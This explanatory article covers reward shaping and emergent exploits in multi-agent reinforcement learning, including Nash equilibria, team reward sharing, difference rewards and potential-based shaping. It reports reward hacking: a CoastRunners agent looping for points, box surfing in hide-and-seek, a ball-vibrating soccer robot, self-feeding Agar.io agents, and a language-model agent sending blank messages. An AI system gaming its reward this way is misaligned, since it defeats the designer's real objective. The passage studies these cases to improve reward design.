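# Reward shaping and emergent exploits in multi-agent reinforcement learning

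## What rewards, shaping and exploits are when several agents learn together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward as it acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Designers often add rewards or penalties beyond those that define the task, which is called reward shaping. Agents often respond with strategies nobody planned. Some of these strategies earn reward through a flaw in the simulated physics, the rules or the scoring, and these are called exploits. Designers often try to close an exploit by changing the rewards, but this also changes which other strategies benefit an agent.

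### One learner, then several

Researchers usually model a single agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state, meaning a full description of whatever bears on what can happen next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and the rule may involve probabilities. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

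G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a preprint that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells. The agent can step left or right; a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand cell, and nothing more happens after that. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable return V from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because a failed step leaves the agent in the same cell with its future return discounted once. That gives V ≈ 0.976, and the same reasoning gives about 0.857 from the left-hand cell. In both cells the best policy is to step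 right. The designer specified only the reward, and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects it. This is convenient in a corridor but less so in a physics simulator, where there are many ways to collect the same reward.

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the model to several agents. The environment's next state depends on the actions of all the agents, and each agent receives its own reward. Garrido-Merchán treats these two changes as the only formal difference from the single-agent case and the source of every difficulty in the multi-agent one. If all the agents always receive the same reward, they form a team. If two agents' rewards always sum to zero, one gains exactly what the other loses. Mixed-motive games lie between these two cases, with agents whose interests partly agree and partly conflict.

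When other agents affect the return, an agent's best policy depends on theirs. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most when the others' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing alone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where agents A and B each choose, once and at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. Each cell gives A's reward, then B's.

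| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both would earn more if they both cooperated, but then either could gain 2 by defecting alone. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the agents or the designer.

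### Why one agent's reward is everyone's business

If every policy but one stays fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the other agents are part of the environment, and single-agent methods keep their usual guarantees. In a real training run, the other agents are learning too. An action that led to high reward earlier may lead to low reward now because another agent's policy has changed, and the standard proofs that learning converges no longer apply. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

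A designer who changes one agent's reward can therefore change which actions are best for all the agents. In the stag hunt, another two-agent game, two hunters who go after a stag together get a reward of 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1, and one who hunts a hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Suppose A and B are hunting stag together, and the designer gives A an extra 1.5 for every hare, perhaps to encourage some activity early in training. A now gets 4.5 for a hare, which is more than the 4 for sharing a stag, so A switches. B's reward function has not changed, but B would now get only 1 for hunting stag alone, so B switches too. Measured by the task reward (the reward that defines the task, before any additions), each agent has dropped from 4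 to 3.

Many experiments deliberately encourage this mutual adjustment through self-play, in which agents train against current or past copies of themselves. Whatever one side learns becomes a new problem for the other, and researchers call the resulting sequence an autocurriculum.

In a well-known experiment, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams by self-play to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). At each step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' line of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Both teams can push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but the walls are fixed. Each round starts with a preparation phase, during which the seekers cannot move and neither team earns any reward. An agent that goes too far outside the play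 area receives a penalty of 10. The agents received no reward for touching objects, building or exploring, yet they went through six phases of strategy and counter-strategy, which included building shelters from boxes.

### Four things a designer can change

Strictly, reward shaping means adding rewards or penalties to those that define the task, to steer or speed up learning. A designer who dislikes the agents' behavior also has other options, and the hide-and-seek rules make the differences easy to see.

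The designer can change which agents receive the task reward. Hide-and-seek rewards hiders as a team, so a perfectly concealed hider still loses a point if a teammate stands in the open. If the designers had rewarded each hider for its own concealment, hiders would have had less reason to shelter one another. Garrido-Merchán calls the choice between shared, opposed and unrelated rewards the most consequential line in an environment's specification.

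Reward shaping adds rewards for signs of progress, such as 0.1 each time a hider moves a box towards a doorway. The hide-and-seek designers added no such rewards. Shaping helps most when the task reward is so rare that a learner seldom finds it, but agents may collect the shaping rewards and neglect the task. Some forms of shaping provably leave the set of equilibria unchanged.

A penalty reduces the reward for a behaviour or a state, as with the 10 points for leaving the play area. Designers generally want guidance to leave the best policy unchanged and a penalty to change it. Garrido-Merchán illustrates such a deliberate change with a road toll. Drivers choose between one road that always costs 1 and another whose cost equals the share of traffic on it. The variable road never costs more than 1, so all the drivers take it, and each incurs a cost of 1. A toll equal to the share of traffic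 doubles the cost that drivers on that road perceive. Half of them then move to the other road, and the average cost, excluding the toll, falls to 0.75. More learning by the drivers would not have produced this result, because they were already at an equilibrium.

The last option is to leave the rewards alone and change the rules, meaning what agents can do or what happens when they do it. The preparation phase is one such rule. A solid wall around the play area would be another, and it would keep agents inside unless a bug in the physics engine let them through. With a 10-point penalty for crossing the boundary, a well-trained agent will still cross if it can gain more than 10 points on the other side.

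### What makes a strategy an exploit

An exploit is a strategy that earns high reward through a feature of the environment, rules or scoring that the designer did not intend to reward. In a single-agent example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent learned to loop through three targets, which scored more than finishing the race. This was also reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while doing worse on the objective it stands for, in this case racing.

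Other cases are harder to classify, because the definition depends on what the designer intended, and the code contains only the rewards. Baker and colleagues describe one strategy in both ways. Late in training, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the simulation permits because agents can propel themselves even when they are not standing on the ground. In their account of how strategies emerged, Baker and colleagues count this "box surfing" as a new strategy, but they later list it among the "small inaccuracies" that agents exploit and the "unwanted behaviors" that designers would like to prevent. OpenAI's announcement of the work is similarly divided. In it, OpenAI presents with evident pride some strategies that "we did not know our environment supported", and later warns that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine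 in ways the builders did not intend.

"Unintended" can mean either that the designer did not foresee a behaviour or that the designer would want to remove it after seeing it. A seeker that leans a ramp against a wall and climbs over may surprise the person who put the ramp there, but few people would call that a bug. Box surfing is harder to classify. A researcher who hopes to transfer the learned skills to a physical robot has good reason to remove it, since no real box moves that way, but one who is studying whether competition alone can produce inventive behaviour may reasonably count it as a success. The visibility reward does not resolve this disagreement, because the surfing seeker finds hiders, which is the behaviour it rewards. This also makes it hard to call box surfing reward hacking, even for people who are sure that it is an exploit.

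One way around the argument is to write down a second, "true" objective and count as a hack any policy that raises the measured reward while lowering the true one. This works well when the true objective is known but impractical to measure at every step. Often, though, a designer who could state the objective that precisely would already have used it as the reward. Garrido-Merchán approaches the question from mechanism design, the part of game theory that deals with writing rules for self-interested players. In this view, an agent that hacks its reward resembles a contractor who exploits a badly written contract. The fault does seem to lie with the contract, but the comparison doesn't help the designer decide which surprises are faults. To decide that, the designer has to say what the game is for, preferably before training produces a clever strategy that could sway their judgment.

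### Exploiting an opponent, and shaping one

Game theorists also speak of exploiting an opponent, which means profiting because the opponent's policy is not a best response, and this need not involve a bug. Garrido-Merchán computes a small zero-sum game that is worth 4.737 to one agent when both sides play optimally. Against one particular weak opponent, a fixed policy earns that agent 6.711. The extra 1.974 comes from the opponent's bad play and would vanish if the opponent learned its best response. In hide-and-seek, a seeker that walks through a doorway the hiders left unblocked exploits the hiders, whereas a seeker on a moving box exploits the simulator. Further training should teach the hiders to block doorways. It does not repair the physics, although opponents can sometimes stop the other side from using a flaw, as the hiders eventually did by locking the boxes in place.

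"Shaping" can also mean opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to influence what another agent learns, without altering the rewards as a designer does in reward shaping. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried this with copies of a small language model that played repeated two-by-two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners, each treating the other as a fixed part of the environment, ended in mutual defection, with an average reward of 1. The researchers then replaced one of them with a "shaper". The ordinary learner updated its policy after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them. Training could therefore favour moves that increased the shaper's later rewards by changing what the other agent learned. The shapers steered their opponents into exploitable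 positions in the competitive games and towards coordination in the cooperative ones.

The same experiment used ordinary reward shaping. The models had to answer with one of two legal moves, and the researchers penalized any other output.

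## Choosing who is rewarded for what

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium if each agent receives its own payoff. A designer can change this by changing who receives the payoffs, without altering the payoffs themselves. The designer could reward each agent with the sum of both payoffs, or with its own payoff minus the other's. The table shows A's reward under each scheme.

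| A's move, B's move | A's own payoff | Sum of both payoffs | A's payoff minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When each agent's reward is the sum, A gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting if B cooperates. If B defects, A gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant choice for both agents, meaning the best one whatever the other agent does.

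With the difference as its reward, A gets 5 more by defecting, whether B cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give 0, so the agents have nothing to gain from cooperating. A can even gain from an act that harms both agents. If the act lowers A's original reward by 1 and B's by 3, the difference rises by 2 in A's favor. Opposed rewards suit a contest like hide-and-seek, where one side can succeed only if the other fails, but they encourage waste in a task where both agents could do well.

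Sharing rewards doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. If each hunter in the earlier stag hunt receives the sum of both rewards, two stag hunters get 8 each, two hare hunters get 6 each, and hunters who choose differently get 4 each. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone lowers the shared reward from 6 to 4.

### Sharing by degrees in OpenAI Five

Designers can also have agents share only some rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes the training of OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five heroes compete, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. Some rewards went to every hero on the team, such as 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying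 a tower. Others went only to the individual hero, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained and −1 for dying.

The designers made the rewards zero-sum between the teams by subtracting the enemies' average reward from each hero's. Gold that both teams gather at the same rate then cancels out, so a team is rewarded only for gaining an advantage. Without the subtraction, both teams could in principle have collected high rewards by leaving each other alone.

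Within a team, a weight called team spirit, written τ, set the degree of sharing:

r = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own rewards, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average. If a hero lowers its own reward by 1 and raises a teammate's by 3, the team's total rises by 2 and its average by 0.4. The hero's reward then changes by −(1 − τ) + 0.4τ, or 1.4τ − 1, so helping raises it only if τ is above 1/1.4, about 0.71. Below that value, a hero also gains from the opposite act, which adds 1 to its own reward and takes 3 from a teammate's. The threshold rises with team size because the average divides the gain among more agents. It would be 0.5 for two agents and about 0.98 for a hundred.

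OpenAI began training at τ = 0.3, where the helpful act in this example reduces the hero's reward by 0.58, and eventually raised τ to 1. In a second, shorter run called Rerun, the researchers raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8 over a day or two, starting about 13 days in. At 0.8, the same act increases the hero's reward by 0.12. They had planned to raise τ to 1, but Rerun reached the original system's skill level first.

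The designers wanted τ = 1 in the end, because only the team's success counts. They started low because sharing makes the reward noisy. With full sharing, a hero that has just learned to land a blow receives a fifth of the credit, mixed with the results of whatever its four teammates, also beginners, were doing. Small tests supported this choice, as τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the very start, though 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The tests covered only the early stages, so the designers could only hypothesize that full sharing works best late in training. They also tried drawing τ at random from four values for each game and showing the agents which one applied, hoping to encourage both selfless and selfish play. They soon decided that this wasn't helping and turned it off.

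The timing of the increase in τ may have affected how agents handled the Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that either side can then pick up. In Rerun, the agents' skill dropped as they began to use the Rapier but kept improving when the researchers banned it. In the original run, the researchers added the Rapier only after τ reached 1 and saw no such drop. Berner and colleagues suggest that passing such a valuable item around may have made rewards too erratic for the network to predict.

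Partial sharing can also create a kind of game that neither extreme would produce. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the team spirit formula makes cooperation the better reply to a defector once τ passes 0.4, but the better reply to a cooperator only once τ passes 0.8. At τ = 0.6, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3.5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and an agent facing a defector gets 1 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating. The stable outcome without randomizing is therefore one defector and one cooperator, with raw payoffs of 5 and 0, and the cooperator has no reason to change. A designer who looked only at the total payoff would see it rise from 2 to 5 and might miss that one agent was now living off the other. (Inequity aversion, which charges agents for unequal rewards, targets that kind of outcome.)

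### Free-riding and the noise in a shared reward

Full sharing removes an agent's reason to take from its teammates, but it can also remove its reason to work. Suppose four agents split a reward equally, and each can do a job that adds 2 to the total but brings that agent alone a penalty of 1, perhaps for using battery charge. The worker gets back 0.5, so it ends up 0.5 worse off. Each agent does best by idling while the others work, which economists call free-riding. If all four idle, each gets 0, but if all four worked, each would get 1. This happens because the agents share the benefit of a job but not the penalty. If the designer subtracts the penalty from the shared total instead, each job adds a net 1 and the worker gains 0.25.

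Agents may also learn to idle even when idling gives them no advantage. When all agents receive the same team reward, an agent that stands still while its teammates score receives as much as they do, so the learning algorithm reinforces standing still. If an agent's early attempts to help get in its teammates' way, standing still brings a higher reward than trying. Working out which agent's actions produced a reward is called the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as teams grow, because each agent's effect on the total reward becomes small compared with that of the rest of the team.

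### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

Difference rewards are an attempt to keep the team's goal and remove most of the noise. If G is the team's performance, an agent receives

D = G(all agents) − G(agent replaced by a default)

The default can be a standard action or the agent's absence. In a one-step game, the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so any change of action that raises D raises G by the same amount. The agent's best responses are therefore the same as under the full team reward.

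Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared individual, team and difference rewards on a simulated beach with 100 agents and five sections. A section with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven visitors. Half the agents start at one hotel and half at another, and each can stay or move to an adjacent section. Because there are far too many agents for every section to be pleasant, the best arrangement puts seven agents in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, for a total of about 10.3. Putting 20 agents in every section gives about 5.7.

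If each agent's reward is the value of its own section, the even spread is an equilibrium. An agent that moves to another section makes that section more crowded, so its reward falls from about 1.15 to 1.05. The best arrangement isn't stable, because an agent in the crowd of 72 can raise its reward from almost nothing to 2.55 by joining a section of seven.

Difference rewards reverse both incentives. In the even spread, an agent lowers the value of its section by 0.110 but would lower the value of another section by only 0.103, so it gains by moving, and a crowd starts to form. In the best arrangement, an agent in the crowd lowers the team's reward by about 0.0003. Joining a section of seven would lower it by 0.024, so the agent stays where it is.

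Over 30 runs of a one-step version, Devlin and colleagues found that agents performed poorly with individual rewards, much better with the team total, and better still with difference rewards. Adding potential-based shaping to difference rewards made learning even faster. The team total and the difference reward favour the same actions here, so the gap in performance is due to noise in the team total, which the 99 other agents also affect.

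Difference rewards can fail to coordinate agents that duplicate each other's work. Suppose two agents can each watch one of two sites, a northern one worth 10 and a southern one worth 4, and a site counts once however many agents watch it. If both watch the northern site, G is 10. Removing either agent would leave G at 10, so each gets D = 0. If one agent moves south, it gets D = 4 and G rises to 14. But both agents have the same incentive to move. If they move together, the northern site is empty, G drops to 4, and each gets D = 0 again. Agents that update their policies at the same time can keep moving back and forth together.

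The problem is starker without the southern site. Each of two agents at the northern site gets D = 0 whether it stays or leaves, so neither has a reason to stay, although one of them must. If leaving saves even a little fuel, both may leave. The full team reward has the same flaw, because G doesn't fall when only one of the two leaves.

One alternative is to split the credit using the Shapley value, which Garrido-Merchán treats as game theory's counterpart to credit assignment. It averages what an agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. At the northern site, the agent that arrives first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. This gives both a reason to stay, even in the two-site version, where the team would do better if one moved south. Moving would earn that agent only 4, so both stay and the team gets 10 instead of 14. Shapley credits always add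 up to the team's total, but an agent that maximizes its own credit may still pass up a chance to help the team.

Both methods also require an estimate of how the team would have done without an agent, which is difficult when, for example, the agents are robots that each see only a camera image. In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace this estimate with comparisons made by a model that handles both text and images. At each step, the model compares the robots' camera views two at a time and picks the robot that is contributing more. A statistical ranking method turns these choices into scores, and changes in the scores become additional rewards. In tasks such as herding simulated sheep, with two to four robots that could enter or drop out midway, the approach outperformed the methods they compared it with. Wang and colleagues also prove that the scores converge given enough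 comparisons. However, the converged scores reflect the model's judgments, which may be wrong, so a robot might be rewarded for merely looking useful on camera.

### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Credit assignment has become a practical problem for teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, an existing method that trains two agents to solve maths problems together. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and checks the work, a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps, and they take turns until they reach an answer. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. ReMA rewards only the final answer and gives every turn equal credit for it.

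After training, the reasoning agent often produced blank messages, or just copied or summarized what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. With an instruction not to give trivial responses, accuracy was 75.6%, but the reasoning agent was still less influential than before training.

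The two agents share one set of weights and one reward, and neither is penalised separately for sending messages, so the lazy agent isn't free-riding on the other's effort in the economic sense. Zhang and colleagues trace its laziness to the training formula. ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the update by T, the number of turns in the conversation, to avoid favouring long conversations. A turn in a two-turn conversation therefore counts three times as much as an otherwise identical turn in a six-turn one. If both conversations end in the right answer, training pushes harder towards the short one. In general, the shorter conversation has more influence unless the longer one's undivided contribution is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so they received the stronger push.

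Zhang and colleagues' formula explains why the bias favours short conversations when the answers are right, but it implies that the bias favours long ones when the answers are wrong, because dividing by a smaller T makes the penalty larger. They say instead that the bias favours short conversations in both cases, because training penalizes shorter wrong ones less. Experiments are needed to determine how the formula's two opposing effects balance out.

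Their remedy, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division by T and adds a bonus for messages that influence the next one, averaged over messages with similar meanings so that the wording matters less. The reasoning agent can also discard its earlier work and restart. It earns a reward if restarting makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in an incorrect one.

The researchers tested models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on seven maths benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

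| | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, instructions only | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Despite the drop on MATH500, ReMA improved on the untrained pair on average, but a single trained agent did better than the ReMA pair. With Dr. MAMR, the pair overtook the single agent. However, the averages include some very small tests. AIME24, for example, has only 30 questions, of which the smaller model answered four correctly with ReMA (13.3%), five as a single agent (16.7%) and six with Dr. MAMR (20%).

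Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the remedy one at a time. On OlympiadBench, a larger set, the smaller model scored 52.3% with the full method, 47.9% when they restored the division by T, 45.3% without the influence bonus and 50.6% without restarts. So the flaw in the formula appears to be only part of the cause, and the influence bonus helped at least as much as removing the division.

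Like a difference reward, the bonus compares what happens with and without an agent's contribution, but it measures the effect on the next message rather than on the team's result. A confident mistake can therefore earn an agent a large bonus if it strongly influences the next message. The reward for the final answer should discourage such mistakes, provided it outweighs the bonus.

### Training on altered rewards to find better strategies

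Changing who receives the rewards changes which equilibria exist, but learners may still settle on a poor one. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a harsher stag hunt. Two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each. A hunter who takes a hare gets 3 if the other goes after the stag and 1 if the other also takes a hare. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets a large negative reward, for example −10.

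With a loss of 10, hunting stag has the higher expected reward only if the other hunter does the same with a probability above 11/12, or about 92%. If both agents start with random probabilities of hunting stag and both are below 11/12, each learns to hunt stag less often, which makes stag even less attractive to the other. The chance that at least one starts above 11/12 is about 16%, which is the upper limit Tang and colleagues prove for the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium. With a loss of 100, the limit falls to about 2%. In their experiments with a standard learning algorithm, agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the loss grew. More generally, Garrido-Merchán describes how noisy agents that learn independently select the equilibrium that is safer when the other's choice is uncertain, even if another equilibrium gives everyone a higher reward.

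Sharing rewards would help in this game. If each hunter receives the sum of both payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice once the other hunter does so with a probability above 37.5%. Tang and colleagues treat sharing as a special case of a broader method, reward randomization. They draw new payoffs at random, train agents on them, score the resulting policies on the original payoffs, and keep the best. Some of the random games make hunting stag easy to learn. Because hunting stag together is still an equilibrium of the original game, neither agent gains by abandoning it alone when the original payoffs return. If all four payoffs come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the chance of finding the stag equilibrium in N attempts is at least 1 − 0.6^N. With ten attempts, the chance is more than 99%, however large the loss in the original game.

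A larger game has too many possible reward functions to sample freely, so the researchers varied only the weights on a few events. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a five-by-five grid get 5 each for catching a monster together, 2 for eating an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. Ordinary training led to a strategy with lower rewards, even when the agents shared rewards or had extra incentives to explore. Under some altered rewards, such as those with no reward for apples and no penalty, the agents learned to wait for the monster together. After further training on the original rewards, they learned to meet first and then approach the monster side by side, which brought higher rewards. The full method found this strategy every time, though each experiment used only three random seeds.

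Reward randomization is easiest to apply when one equilibrium is best for every agent. All the equilibria that Tang and colleagues found gave both agents equal reward, so they could rank policies by one agent's reward. When different equilibria favour different agents, the designer has to decide whose reward counts, and randomization doesn't help with that decision.

It can also uncover strategies the designer may not want. The researchers tried a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. In one setting, an agent earned reward for any mass it ate from the other, and the other lost no reward for being eaten. When the agents fully shared their rewards, the smaller one hardly hunted and waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. With a lower bonus for eating the partner, the agents sometimes took turns splitting off part of themselves for the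 other to eat. Each transfer earned a reward but added no mass to the pair.

The best policy found in this setting combined joint hunting with such mutual sacrifice and scored 8.9, against 3.3 for ordinary training of a population of agents. Tang and colleagues attribute much of its advantage over a more cooperative policy to the sacrifices. They had left out the penalty for losing mass to encourage interaction, and they present the cycle as a surprising new strategy. A designer who wanted better hunting, however, would call it an exploit of the scoring. In the standard setting, where an agent's reward falls by the amount of mass it loses, the full method scored 4.3 and ordinary population training scored 3.8.

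## Adding guidance rewards without changing the equilibria

Sharing rewards and splitting credit help agents learn from a result once they reach it. When agents almost never reach it, as in a soccer game that rewards only goals, designers often use reward shaping.

David Andre and Astro Teller trained a robot to play soccer and added a reward for touching the ball, since possession matters in the game. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports that the robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

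Some made-up numbers show why this behaviour was worth learning. Suppose each touch earns 0.1, the robot can touch the ball every second step, and γ = 0.99. Touching the ball forever is then worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 5.0

A goal worth 1 that is 20 steps away is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The robot does about six times better by vibrating.

The designer could reduce the touch reward. Delaying this goal by two steps lowers the robot's return by about 0.016, so scoring would be the better choice if the touch reward were below that. But when the goal is 200 steps away, the same delay lowers the return by only 0.0027. A touch reward small enough to be safe at every distance may be too small to guide the robot.

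### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed giving every state a score Φ, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The agent's extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it reaches a better state and loses when it falls back. Over three steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, the extra rewards add up to

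[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. The sum is the same whatever route the agent took from s₀ to s_T.

For the soccer robot, let Φ be 0.1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise, and let the discount factor be 0.99. Touching the ball gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Moving off it on the next step gives −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099. The two rewards cancel exactly, so the robot gains no shaping reward by repeating the loop.

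If we start counting while the robot is touching the ball, each loop adds up to a slightly negative number, and an endless series of loops adds up to −0.1. A robot that leaves the ball for good also loses 0.1. Vibrating therefore has no advantage over leaving, and the choice between them depends on the task reward.

### Why the equilibria stay the same

For a single agent, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to Markov games, where the shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. The designer can shape any number of the agents, and each can have its own potential.

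The proof considers one agent at a time and holds the other agents' policies fixed. By the cancellation above, the agent's shaped return over any possible sequence of states, actions and rewards from the starting state s₀ equals its original return minus Φ(s₀), as long as the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes. This term vanishes in an endless game with bounded potentials because γᵀ shrinks towards zero.

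A policy's expected return is an average over such sequences, so it also falls by Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so all its policies lose the same amount. Their ranking stays the same, and so do the agent's best responses. This holds for every agent, whatever policies the others follow. A Nash equilibrium consists of mutual best responses, so the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original.

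In the earlier stag hunt, by contrast, an extra 1.5 for each hare destroyed the stag equilibrium. Potential-based shaping could not have done that, because in a game that lasts a single step it only subtracts the same constant from every outcome. It cannot help in such a game either. It becomes useful when agents pass through intermediate states, such as being close to the stag.

In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved the same result by a different method. They also proved a converse: if a shaping reward depends on the states before and after a move but is not potential-based, it changes the equilibria of at least one game.

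Their proof constructs such a game. One agent can go from a first state to a third either directly or through a second, and the other agents' actions make no difference. The direct route has a task reward of 0.1 and the detour has none, so the agent should go directly. If the designer adds 0.2 for entering the second state, with no matching loss for leaving it, the detour gives the agent a higher total reward and it goes that way instead. The general proof measures how far the shaping departs from the potential-based form and sets the task reward to half that amount, so the shaping always reverses the choice.

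The converse still allows some other bonuses to leave a particular game's equilibria unchanged. For example, a touch reward of 0.01 would have been harmless with the goal 20 steps away. But a designer who uses such a bonus has to check it against the particular game, which isn't necessary with a potential.

### Guidance as a starting belief

If shaping changes neither the equilibria nor the best responses, it may seem odd that it affects learning at all. Devlin and Kudenko explain the effect using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the estimate:

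Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate.

Two learners that go through the same experiences make identical adjustments at every step if one receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at zero, while the other receives no shaping but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s′) for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current state. Because the next state's estimate is discounted by γ, the second learner's error also contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

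The two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that selects actions by comparing the estimates for different actions therefore works the same way for both learners. Eric Wiewiora proved this for one agent in 2003, and Devlin and Kudenko showed that it still holds when other agents are learning too.

Potential-based shaping is thus equivalent to giving a Q-learner initial estimates of how good each state is. A lone Q-learner that keeps exploring eventually corrects bad estimates and finds the best policy. Several learners may not, because each one's early behaviour changes what the others experience and learn. The group may settle on a different equilibrium before the agents correct their estimates.

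Choosing a potential is also harder when a game has several equilibria. Lu and colleagues show that the ideal potential for a state is the return an agent can expect from it at equilibrium, because the agent can then identify the best action from the immediate reward alone. With several equilibria, the same state can have several such values, so a designer who picks one set of values also steers the agents towards one equilibrium.

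### The same equilibria, but a different outcome

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game for two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, which ends with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent chooses action a or b. They get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't.

Their account has three equilibria: taking the safe route, matching on a, and matching on b. If agent 1 could be sure what agent 2 would do on the risky route, it could match that action and get 10 instead of the safe route's 9. But the risky route is worth more than 9 only if the agents match more than 95% of the time, so the safe route is an equilibrium when agent 2's choice is less predictable than that. Agents that are still exploring easily fall short of 95%.

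The researchers trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes, 100 times for each kind of shaping. Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72% of cases. A helpful potential, which gave 5 to the starting state, 10 to the risky route and 15 to a match, raised this to 100%. After 2,000 episodes, these agents were more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became.

A misleading potential gave the 15 to a mismatch instead. The share that learned to match fell to 0%, but the agents didn't learn to mismatch either. They all settled on the safe route within about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle. The potential probably led them to try mismatching first, so Agent 1 learned that the risky route was bad and stopped taking it before the pair had learned to match.

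In another version, agents received bonuses they never had to give back: 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for a mismatch. These agents did learn to mismatch. The table shows the total reward for each outcome. It leaves out a bonus for the starting state, which is the same on every route, and assumes that the misleading potential drops to zero when the episode ends.

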